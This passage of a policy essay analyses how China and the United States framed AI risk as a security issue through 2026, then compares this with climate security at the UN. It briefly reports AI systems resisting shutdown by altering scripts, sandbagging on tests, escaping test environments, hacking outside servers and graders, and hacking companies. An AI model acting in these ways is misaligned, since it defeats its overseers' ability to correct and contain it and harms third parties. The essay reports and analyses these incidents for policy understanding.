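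Zeng drew on policy documents, leaders' speeches and Chinese debate about AI, and found two reasons why security language caught on. One was a historical anxiety about technology, since Chinese schoolchildren learn that their country fell behind industrially and that foreign powers then invaded it. The other was the Party's concern for its hold on power. He concluded that securitization might rally domestic support for the government's ambitions, but could also encourage an inward-looking techno-nationalism that would damage China's technology and security.

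In Zeng's account, alarm makes people build AI faster, whereas the scientists who called for a pause in March 2023 raised an alarm to stop them. The Chinese case is closer to Leopold Aschenbrenner's call for an American national effort, and Zeng described it three years before Aschenbrenner's essay.

Documents can show what the central government wanted people to believe, but they are much weaker evidence of whether anyone acted on those beliefs. A mayor who subsidized an AI park in 2019 may have done so out of fear for the nation or to win a promotion. Zeng also wrote before ChatGPT, when Chinese officials had little reason to worry about chatbots.

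The evidence for his warning about techno-nationalism is mixed. Yang Jianlei (2026), in *The Stronger AI Becomes, the More We Need What?*, argues the opposite, that foreign pressure pushes Chinese engineers towards better designs, though he admits that others still control the supply of high-end training chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that Chinese companies made more than 41 percent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025, and that by March 2026 the best American model was only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on a popular benchmark. Self-reliance has not crippled Chinese AI, but nobody knows how well its developers would have done with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

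### What the official texts warn about

China's main statements on AI since 2023 name quite different dangers, depending partly on whom they address.

| Text | Main dangers | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Misuse by terrorists and criminals; manipulation of public opinion; exclusive blocs and technological monopolies | Equal rights for all countries to develop AI; testing by level of risk; human control |
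| AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Faulty models and misuse; a future AI that competes with people for control | Technical safeguards and shared responsibility |
| Politburo study session, April 2025 | "Unprecedented" risks, mostly unspecified; reliance on foreign chips and software | Self-reliance; monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Unequal access to AI; misuse; weak data protection; energy use | Shared infrastructure and standards; risk assessment |
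| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | A sudden leap in AI's intelligence; effects on jobs and ethics | A new principle of preventing loss of control |
| Framework 3.0, September 2026 | AI agents that break rules; AI that accelerates its own progress; export controls | Graded precautions; research into shared rules on catastrophic risk |

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It demanded equal rights to develop AI in response to American chip controls, and China's vice minister repeated the demand almost word for word at Bletchley. The initiative also called on governments to keep AI under human control, so China's objection to foreign restrictions and its concern about the technology appeared together from the start.

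The April 2025 session mattered because the Politburo, the Party's top 24 leaders, attended it. Xi spent much of it on catching up in chips and basic software. He also called for a system of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response to make AI "safe, reliable and controllable". The same three-part system appears in his July 2026 speech in Shanghai and in Framework 3.0. Governments normally respond to an emergency with new measures, but this plan makes emergency response a permanent part of government. It therefore resembles Corry's riskification more than the Copenhagen School's securitization.

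In July 2025 the premier, Li Qiang, presented the action plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which was established there a year later. Chen Zhimin (2026), in *China's Three Paths to Leading Global AI Governance*, calls it the first intergovernmental organization for AI. He emphasises its value to developing countries that want a say in the rules and help with their own projects. The plan is mostly about access and development. Its paragraph on anquan (safety or security) includes proposals to assess risks and share information about threats.

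The technical frameworks are blunter than the diplomatic texts. The 2024 version said nobody could rule out a future AI that would acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The 2025 version added that this might follow an unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. An expert commentary on the internet regulator's website then explained that the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

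Some of these risks had already appeared by 2026. Framework 3.0 describes models that altered a shutdown script to keep working, models that hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and one that broke out of its test environment and entered a real outside system. The preface says that AI already shows a tendency to accelerate its own improvement, and raises the question of whether people will still be able to predict and control where it goes.

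The same framework makes innovation the first priority for officials, and it is not binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar interviewed in Chinese Press's *AI Safety Governance Upgraded Again* (2026), describes it as guidance that regulators can still use as a standard for judging companies. In May 2026, the internet regulator and other bodies issued more specific rules for AI agents. Under these rules, developers should get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users have the final say over an agent's decisions.

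### Rejecting the slowdown

Chinese publications disagreed about the danger throughout 2026. The scientist Yi Zeng (not to be confused with Jinghan Zeng) had warned the UN Security Council of human extinction in 2023. In February 2026 he discussed superintelligence with a commentator from the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily* (2026). He thought it better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations than to rush humanity into a disaster. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), was subtitled "Better slow than sorry". In July he told a forum in Beijing that the risk of human extinction from AI had always existed (Guancha, *The Risk of AI Replacing Humans*, 2026).

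Yang took the opposing view in a June essay in a sister journal of the Party's theoretical magazine *Qiushi*. Yang described panic about machines replacing people as a fog that could lead to strategic misjudgement, and insisted that AI is a tool with no will of its own.

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Who Should Take the Blame for AI That May Be Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan 2026), published on *Qiushi*'s website, presented this as the moment people had long feared. The article quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of losing control completely at 10 to 20 percent, and the sceptic Yann LeCun, and noted that more and more people considered the risk real. It blamed American policy for leaving too much to the market.

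In early September, researchers at Anthropic warned that AI could destroy humanity within a decade. The *Global Times*, a nationalist Party newspaper, reported the warning fairly neutrally on 10 September, in an article that David Cowhig, a former American diplomat, translated in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (Cowhig 2026). But the newspaper also attacked Anthropic's call to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, a Bloomberg column, reports that the Chinese government dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" because it saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back (Thorbecke 2026).

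Four days after the *Global Times* report, TC260 released Framework 3.0, which also warned about AI that accelerates its own development. The two positions are compatible if the objection was to the remedy, a slowdown that Americans had proposed and that would preserve American companies' lead. In Roe's terms, Chinese officials accepted part of the identification of the threat but rejected the mobilization. Thorbecke thinks TC260 published an English version of the framework to reach Western readers, which is plausible, though the 2024 version also had an English text.

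Some in Chinese industry had another explanation. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks Americans were debating, and suggested that developers "may need to speed up their pace" in order to "also feel the risks". That would be a dangerous way to learn about them. His doubt was also out of date, since Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had already found a way around the limits of a test environment.

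### The minister's six dangers

On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's main civilian intelligence agency, published an essay on AI in a government magazine on internet policy. JRJ's *China's Minister of State Security* (2026) summarises the six dangers he listed, in this order:

1. Hostile forces use deepfakes and automated commenters to spread political rumours, which threatens political, institutional and ideological security.
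2. American models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber make it easier to find and exploit weaknesses in China's infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies collect secrets with AI, and careless Chinese users hand secrets to foreign AI products.
4. Some countries restrict technology in the name of national security and divide the world's supply chains.
5. Biased algorithms, misuse of personal data and unclear responsibility strain public order and the law.
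6. AI changes warfare, as in the American and Israeli war with Iran.

Chen put *political* security first among his concerns and the governance of society fifth. In China, political security means the Party's rule, and Chen worried less about AI upsetting people than about enemies using it to turn them against the system. Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) notes that Chen did not mention human extinction and describes his top concern as social stability. That description is close, but most governments want social stability, so it obscures Chen's specific concern with the Party's rule.

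Chen placed the essay within Xi's doctrine. In its opening, translated in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), he calls on officials to "unwaveringly implement a holistic approach to national security" and quotes Xi's instructions from April 2025. He also wants China to mobilize the whole nation's resources for AI, with innovation as the driving force and security as the baseline. This fits Jinghan Zeng's argument, since the minister in charge of counterintelligence is also telling his readers to develop the technology.

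In the essay's fourth danger, a minister of state security complains that foreigners use "national security" as a pretext, yet the same essay treats rumours, data leaks and biased software as national security matters. Howard Lutnick was similarly inconsistent about securitization when he renamed the American institute in 2025.

Chinese scholars translate "securitization" as *anquanhua*, and Chinese officials accuse the United States of *fan anquanhua*, or over-securitization. In his July speech, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, and in the next sentence he opposed stretching the concept of national security and putting one country's security above another's.

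### A sentence about human survival

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the journal of the Party's Central Committee, went further than Chen. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), Qing Yuan, probably a pen name, wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free from human constraints. The Chinese text adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and that major anquan risks "threatening human survival" might even appear. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in ability that could happen if AI systems improved AI research and so produced even better systems. *What Real Challenges Face Global AI Governance?* (2026), published on *Qiushi*'s website on 27 November, repeated the sentence.

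Framework 3.0 had already named threats to human survival two months earlier, and the commentary on the regulator's site had done so before that. But those were technical documents, while officials across China read *Qiushi* to learn what the leadership thinks. An official who had avoided the subject as science fiction could now raise it more safely. The tone is very different from that of Yang's essay in June, but the Hugging Face break-in happened between the two, and one article by another author does not prove that the Party changed its mind.

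The warning is also one sentence in a long article, hedged twice with "might". In the same paragraph, Qing Yuan discusses forged recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan later accuses "individual countries" of over-securitizing AI, imposing repeated export controls and excluding developing countries. *Qiushi*'s companion digest, *Jointly Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), proposes remedies that are milder still, starting with "low-sensitivity" projects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief to build trust.

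This repeats the pattern of Bletchley, invoking a threat to humanity without proposing an extraordinary measure to match it. Starting with easy subjects makes some sense when neither side trusts the other. But a joint flood-warning system would do nothing about an intelligence explosion, and Qing Yuan acknowledges that governance already lags behind the technology.

### What the double meaning does

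Diplomats may find the ambiguity of anquan useful. When China signed the Bletchley Declaration, Chinese officials could describe the meeting at home as a summit on AI anquan without specifying whether they meant safety or security. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Chinese and Western scientists, also use anquan in their Chinese name. According to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026), participants at the fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, signed a statement warning that groups with little technical skill might within a year acquire some of the hacking abilities of states, with grave consequences for infrastructure and national security. Neither side seems to have objected to a security warning coming from a "safety" dialogue.

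Hackers and terrorists are an easy case, though, because protection against them counts as both safety and security for China and the United States. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in May that the two governments wanted to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Analysts at Fudan University called this a mutually acceptable story about a shared threat. The agreement may therefore depend more on the choice of enemy than on the vagueness of a word.

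A harsher reading is that talk of AI safety gives the Party cover for political control. Chen's first danger supports this reading, and so does Framework 3.0, which warns that users may trick a model into producing "illegal information", a category that in China includes much political speech as well as bomb recipes. The strongest evidence is that chatbot companies must obey the rules on content, while the most detailed Chinese treatment of AI that resists shutdown is in a non-binding document.

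The Party did not need AI safety as a cover for censorship, however, since it had censored the internet for decades without mentioning rogue AI. A government interested only in censorship would also have little reason to publish a box about models that sabotage their own off switch. China News Service's *AI "Hijacks" a Website and Secretly Builds an "Underground Forum"* (2026), published four days after Chen's essay, reported details of a rogue AI case from China's spy agency, the Ministry of State Security. Chinese officials probably fear losing control of both AI and the public, and some of the same tools address both fears, such as logs of AI agents' actions that would help engineers find faults and police find dissidents.

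The double meaning of anquan does the most harm when negotiators have to define something. Suppose country A promises country B that its power station will operate with anquan. B expects filters on the chimney, but A posts more guards at the gate and reports that it has kept its promise. Framework 3.0 lists chip controls as an AI anquan problem, so a Chinese delegate could raise them in AI talks, and the Americans would think the delegate was changing the subject. Each government also sees the other country's laboratories as a danger. Chen named two American models, and American officials accuse Chinese companies of copying American models.

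Translation explains only part of this. Chinese has a clear term for loss of control, *shikong* (失控), and TC260 uses it. In November 2024 Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, a statement that means much the same in both languages. Negotiators can make themselves understood by naming the event they fear. The channel for reporting AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in September will work only if officials define "incident" just as concretely and decide whether it covers an agent that escapes from a laboratory, a deepfake of a Party leader, or both.

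## Emergency language returns in 2026

Surprisingly, the Trump administration wanted the channel for AI incidents. Nineteen months earlier, Vance had told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, and in September 2026 Trump still opposed regulating AI. During those months, AI systems had begun to do some of what scientists had warned about in 2023, and people who built them had said publicly that they were frightened.

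Lene Hansen's four forms of desecuritization help to explain how the alarm could return so quickly. An issue that has really been solved, as on the Danish–German border, needs a new quarrel to revive it, but one that has only been silenced can return as soon as people talk about it again, because the danger is still there. Suppose country B's health ministry has stopped publishing the number of deaths caused by smoke from country A. One windless week, the border hospitals fill up. An engineer then resigns from A's power station and tells reporters that the filters never worked, and people believe her because she was in a position to know. B's opposition leader repeats her words in parliament and demands a treaty. People can tell from the full hospitals that something is wrong, but they need the engineer to explain it and a politician to ask for a remedy.

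### Mythos and the Beijing summit

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and restricted access to it, because it was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. That skill can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief rob it. According to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, the National Security Agency, an American spy agency, was soon testing Mythos. The White House spent a month arguing over how to regulate such releases, after denouncing that kind of regulation for more than a year. In July, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) described the model's cyberattack abilities as unprecedented, but by then the United States had already eased a ban on it.

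Mythos probably moved officials because it resembled a danger they already knew. Governments have fought hackers for decades and have agencies for the purpose, and officials could see why a better hacking tool was a problem without a theory of superintelligence. Mythos also posed the kind of "demonstrable" risk that Howard Lutnick had told the renamed American institute to study.

The model soon affected diplomacy. The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi*, a Bloomberg report, says that American officials responded to Anthropic's announcement by proposing a regular channel with China on AI. Trump raised the subject with Xi in Beijing in mid-May. On the flight home he told reporters they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time." It is hard to know what he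 had in mind, apart from Xi and Biden's 2024 statement on nuclear weapons.

The two governments agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety after the summit, but had announced few details by July. The White House's 17 May fact sheet on the meeting dealt mostly with economic ties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*.

American specialists disagreed about what talks were for. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, told reporters before the summit that China had used its AI meetings with the Biden administration mainly to gather information about the United States. She said it had often sent diplomats without technical expertise, so she would judge any new talks by whether China sent engineers. In July, Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché in Beijing, defended the talks as a way for Washington to gather similar information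 about how China's AI was developing and where it was vulnerable.

The rivalry continued during the preparations. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that in April, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. The White House also announced measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one.

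### Agents that left the test

The next shock came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Dario Amodei of Anthropic later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group and tried to hack the program grading them.

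Other companies had similar problems. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) links to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies, the first known breakout by one of Google's models. Amodei acknowledged less severe incidents at Anthropic.

The incident at Hugging Face hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Different people can interpret such an event as an embarrassing bug or a warning of disaster. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presented this as a forecast, but he based it on an actual event, whereas the scientists of 2023 had mostly had to argue from theory.

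### A resignation

On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

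Less than 90 minutes later, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he admitted Anthropic did not yet have a plan for superintelligence. Coxon's warning is much harder to dismiss as the complaint of a disgruntled departing employee because a senior colleague who is staying agreed with it.

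Both men's warnings were familiar. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) lists earlier resignations over safety, including Geoffrey Hinton's from Google in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo's from OpenAI in 2024 and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic earlier in 2026. It also cites a large survey in which the median AI researcher gave a disastrous outcome a probability of 5 to 10 percent. Yet Coxon's post had 170 million views within days, and he was soon discussing extinction on national television.

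Smith admits he doesn't know why. He suggests that people may have noticed AI's solution to a famous mathematical problem that week, the Hugging Face attack, or how much better the models had become. All three are changes in the setting rather than the message, which is what Balzacq and other critics of the Copenhagen School would expect. The attack is the most convincing explanation because it gave readers an example of AI acting against its instructions. But posts also spread partly by luck, so one case is not enough to show whether the setting made the difference.

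American politicians quickly took up the subject. According to Smith, Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for people who worked on it. Such a ban would be an extraordinary measure in the full sense of the term, and far harsher than the six-month pause that campaigners wanted in March 2023.

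### "Pace the frontier"

On 12 September, three days after Coxon's announcement, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He still thought the pause proposed in March 2023 had "made little sense", because researchers would have had no good use for the extra time. Studying the risks of the models of that time, he wrote, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers could learn from them how to prevent such behaviour. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

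What made the matter urgent, he wrote, was that AI systems had been speeding up AI research since roughly the summer.

Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like that of an employee. They check its safety practices and training processes and report incidents, much as bank supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's staff.
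2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators could confirm that a company was keeping its promises, but they would not slow anything down by themselves. The slowdown depends on the second step, which in turn depends on competitors and governments. This fits the company's decision in February to drop its promise to take its strictest precautions regardless of what its rivals did.

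Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, quickly agreed with Amodei. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called this a rare moment of agreement among the major laboratories, but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Unlike the extinction statement of 2023, the plan they endorsed would restrict their own work, although posting their approval required no sacrifice.

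Conservatives were divided or hostile. The Washington Free Beacon editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) called Amodei "the most annoying CEO in the country". Trump, whose consent mattered most, resisted the calls for a slowdown.

### Two records of the Washington summit

Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for Xi's state visit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). On 24 September, the first day of talks at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes this as the first time the two leaders jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

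At Bletchley, a British prime minister had warned about the dangers of AI, while a Chinese vice minister insisted on every country's right to develop it. In Washington, Chinese President Xi Jinping asked for AI to be controlled, and the American president preferred to leave it alone. However, Xi named no measure that China would have to take.

The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh, after cooperation against drug traffickers and before two pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The American account is a White House fact sheet, which IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length.

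| | Chinese record | American record |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | Exchange views on SI's risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Channel | For "AI incidents" | For "SI incidents" |
| Terminology | No agreement listed | Both sides will say "super intelligence" |

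The substance is the same, and the difference in vocabulary has little to do with fear. Trump wanted to drop the word "artificial" because he thought it made intelligence sound "fake". But the new name causes confusion. Hubinger used "superintelligence" for future systems that might kill everyone, but American officials now use it for AI in general. Sanders could ban the systems Hubinger described without banning most of what the officials mean by the word. A dialogue on "SI" might be about the danger that frightened Coxon or about the whole industry.

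Both accounts also give little detail about what the channel would do. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had specified what each side would tell the other. Y. Tony Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, writes that in practice the channel was an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, with no standing technical staff.

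Yang thinks the comparison with the Cold War hotline is partly mistaken. A few states own nuclear weapons and know where they keep them, but developers around the world can download an AI model. If one of them lost control of it, Bessent and He might not know. Yang would prefer an early-warning system like those for disease outbreaks. A line between two senior officials could still be useful if, say, American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing suspected an attack, though it would help less with finding out what the agents had done.

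In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, analysts say the summit produced no major breakthroughs but created working groups that might keep disputes from escalating. The US and Chinese militaries also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they held hands and briefly hugged, but they did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls. Trump told the assembled leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi again asked for human control of AI. According to Xinhua's Russian-language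 account of his meeting with Trump, he called on both countries to increase contacts and coordination and to prevent the risks of AI.

The two leaders also agreed on what BigGo Finance called "minimum guardrails", but did not define them. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence and were both very interested in it, but had not gone into what it meant.

The next day, Bessent gave the most specific account of an agreement in a television interview, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said at one point that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. Only the second version would let a drone choose its own target in a minor skirmish. Under either version, an officer who spent a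 few seconds approving a computer's list of targets might count as "involved".

The pledge covers more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it is much vaguer. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work. Each government would need a way to check that the other was complying, but software inside a weapon is very hard to inspect from abroad.

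### Compared with 2023

The warnings of 2026 started closer to the technology than those of 2023, and asked for more.

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actors | Scientists and company heads, then Britain's prime minister | Anthropic researchers, company heads and some American politicians; Xi in milder terms |
| Audience | The public and the governments at Bletchley | The American public and Congress, Trump and Xi |
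| Referent object | Civilization, then humanity | Humanity, along with computer networks and America's lead |
| Measure requested | A six-month pause, later only "a global priority" | Slower progress and embedded evaluators; in Sanders's case, a ban |
| Measure taken | Voluntary testing, new institutes and a reporting duty | A ban on Mythos, later eased; a dialogue, an incident channel and a spoken pledge on military AI |

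By the test used for Bletchley, the 2026 wave did not securitize the threat to humanity, because no government took an extraordinary measure against it. Neither president agreed to slow AI development. Governments routinely set up dialogues and telephone lines, and a company, Anthropic, made the commitment on evaluators voluntarily.

It is harder to judge whether the audience accepted the threat. Coxon's 170 million views show that people paid attention, but not that they were convinced. Trump let his officials negotiate about incidents but rejected the remedy, and Xi's demand for human control repeated what China had said since 2023. Smith concluded in September that sceptics and China both needed to become "properly scared", which implies that two essential audiences had not yet accepted the threat. Chinese official texts became more explicit about human survival that autumn, but they contained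 no call for emergency measures either.

The Mythos case comes closer to successful securitization. Anthropic warned of a danger to the world's computer systems, the White House accepted that some regulation might be necessary, and the United States banned a commercial model over fears that it would aid cyberattacks. The administration had spent a year attacking AI regulation and would probably not have done this for any other reason. The success was brief, because officials soon loosened the ban. It was also partial, because the ban concerned hacking by people more than loss of control to machines, a less familiar danger that did not lead to as strong a measure.

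### Whose slowdown, and for whom

Critics of the 2023 warnings had suspected the companies of seeking influence, and Amodei's essay revived the charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doesn't think AI companies should police themselves. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei proposed a slowdown. It had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A slowdown can benefit the leading company because its competitors have less chance to catch up.

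Musk and Altman's approval is some evidence against this, because their companies had less to gain from preserving Anthropic's position. Amodei also asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory for every frontier company, which partly answers Karpf's objection. But he did not give any company a date for slowing down.

Opponents of a slowdown also have interests at stake. Hyams, a former chief executive who sits on the board of a campaign group for AI regulation, calls the argument that America must race China a "self-serving con" because many of the people making it have invested in AI. He adds that Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity and often learn by copying American models, so they would probably slow down if the Americans did. That is plausible for companies that depend on distillation, but if American progress slowed, Chinese laboratories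 might also close the gap by doing more of their own research. Hyams's argument therefore supports a short pause better than a long one.

Amodei wanted to protect everyone from uncontrolled AI, and he also promised that pacing would preserve "the United States' lead in AI". That promise makes the plan more acceptable in Washington but less so in Beijing, where officials already saw American calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

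Bessent combined the same two aims in a November interview. He insisted that the agreement on military decisions had nothing to do with competition, and said that American laboratories must keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

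## What climate change and pandemics show about emergency framing

The UN Security Council first debated AIDS in January 2000 and climate change in April 2007, before its first meeting on AI in July 2023. Researchers have therefore had years to study what happens when someone presents a global danger as a security issue. In some countries this framing helped produce laws and funding, while in others it led to military planning or disputes over who was entitled to use it.

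### Climate change at the Security Council

Britain used its presidency of the UN Security Council in April 2007 to introduce climate change as a new subject, as it did with AI sixteen years later. According to the United Nations record, the British chair argued that an unstable climate would worsen "some of the core drivers of conflict", such as migration and competition for resources. Others went further. France called climate change the "number one threat to mankind" (United Nations, 2007), and Papua New Guinea's delegate said small island states faced dangers as serious as "guns and bombs".

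More than 50 delegations spoke in the Security Council's first debate on climate change, and small island states especially welcomed it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change* (2007). China doubted that the subject belonged in the Council, as did Pakistan, which spoke for the Group of 77 developing countries. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, reports that some delegates wanted to leave the subject to the General Assembly. Before the debate, Security Council Report's *Energy, Security and Climate* noted that the American proposal to debate AIDS in 2000 had raised similar questions.

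The Council later mentioned the effects of warming in resolutions on particular places, including Iraq and several African countries, according to PBS's *Russia vetoes U.N. resolution linking climate change to international security*. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed the first resolution devoted to climate-related security risk. It would have asked the secretary-general to make this risk central to the UN's plans for preventing conflict. Twelve of the fifteen members voted for it and 113 countries sponsored it, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against it, and China abstained.

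The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* records Council members' arguments about the draft. India objected that the Council doesn't work by consensus or reflect the interests of developing countries, and said rich countries should provide $1 trillion in climate finance. Russia thought the draft distracted from the real causes of conflict. China's ambassador warned against the "securitization of climate issues" and feared that developed countries would use it as an excuse to avoid their commitments. Kenya voted in favour, but asked why some of the draft's strongest supporters had backed weaker commitments at the Glasgow climate conference a month earlier.

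The draft asked for little more than analysis and planning, and its opponents were mostly worried about the forum. In the UN climate talks nearly 200 governments have to agree, whereas five countries hold vetoes in the Security Council, so India would have lost influence by accepting the security label. This supports Wæver's warning that powerful states can use the label to take control of an issue. But the island states, which have very little power, wanted the label, and a permanent member blocked it.

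### Declaring a climate emergency

National legislatures could use stronger language because they didn't need a foreign government's consent. Britain's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May 2019, on a motion from the opposition leader, Jeremy Corbyn. The declaration did not require the government to act. Eight weeks later Britain adopted a legally binding target of net zero emissions by 2050, but the government's climate advisers had been working on that target for months before the declaration.

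Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019, and the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline the next day. The European Parliament declared a climate emergency that November, and more than 2,000 public authorities, most of them local councils, have now done so. Few of them took extraordinary measures. These declarations committed governments to little, as did the AI extinction statement's call for "a global priority".

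### Who needed protecting

The best evidence on how framing affects policy comes from a comparison of four countries. In *Klimakämpfe*, von Lucke, Diez and Wellmann (2016) examined 574 parliamentary debates from 1990 to 2014, along with campaigners' documents and an average of 20 to 25 interviews per country. They noted whether speakers described climate change as a direct threat or a long-term risk, and whether they wanted to protect a state, particular people or the planet.

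They chose the countries so that wealth alone could not explain the results. The United States and Germany are both rich, while Mexico and Turkey had similar, middling incomes. Yet Germany and Mexico ranked among the ten best performers in an index of climate policy from 2008 to 2013, while the United States and Turkey shared 52nd place.

| Country | Main framing | Who promoted it | What followed |
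|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A threat to the nation | Defence think tanks | Military and intelligence planning; climate bills failed |
| Germany | A threat, and increasingly a risk, to vulnerable people | Scientists, churches, aid and environmental groups | Emission cuts, development aid and climate diplomacy |
| Mexico | A risk to people | Some legislators, foreign governments and campaigners | Civil protection, and some help in passing a climate law in 2012 |
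| Turkey | Very little security framing | Foreign officials and a retired general | Almost nothing |

American think tanks presented warming as a danger to national security because climate policy was deadlocked between the parties and conservatives trusted the armed forces. Greenpeace and similar groups informally agreed to stay out of the effort, since their liberal image might have put conservatives off. Between 2007 and 2010, members of Congress introduced many bills that treated climate change as a security problem, but none became law.

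The military took up the subject instead. The Navy set up a climate task force, the CIA opened a climate centre, and the Pentagon began preparing its bases for bad weather and its troops for disaster relief. These measures were easier to fit into defence planning than cutting emissions. In the toy case, B's army would issue gas masks to the border guards while A went on burning coal. Oels's *Climate Security as Governmentality* describes a more general shift in climate security from precaution to preparedness.

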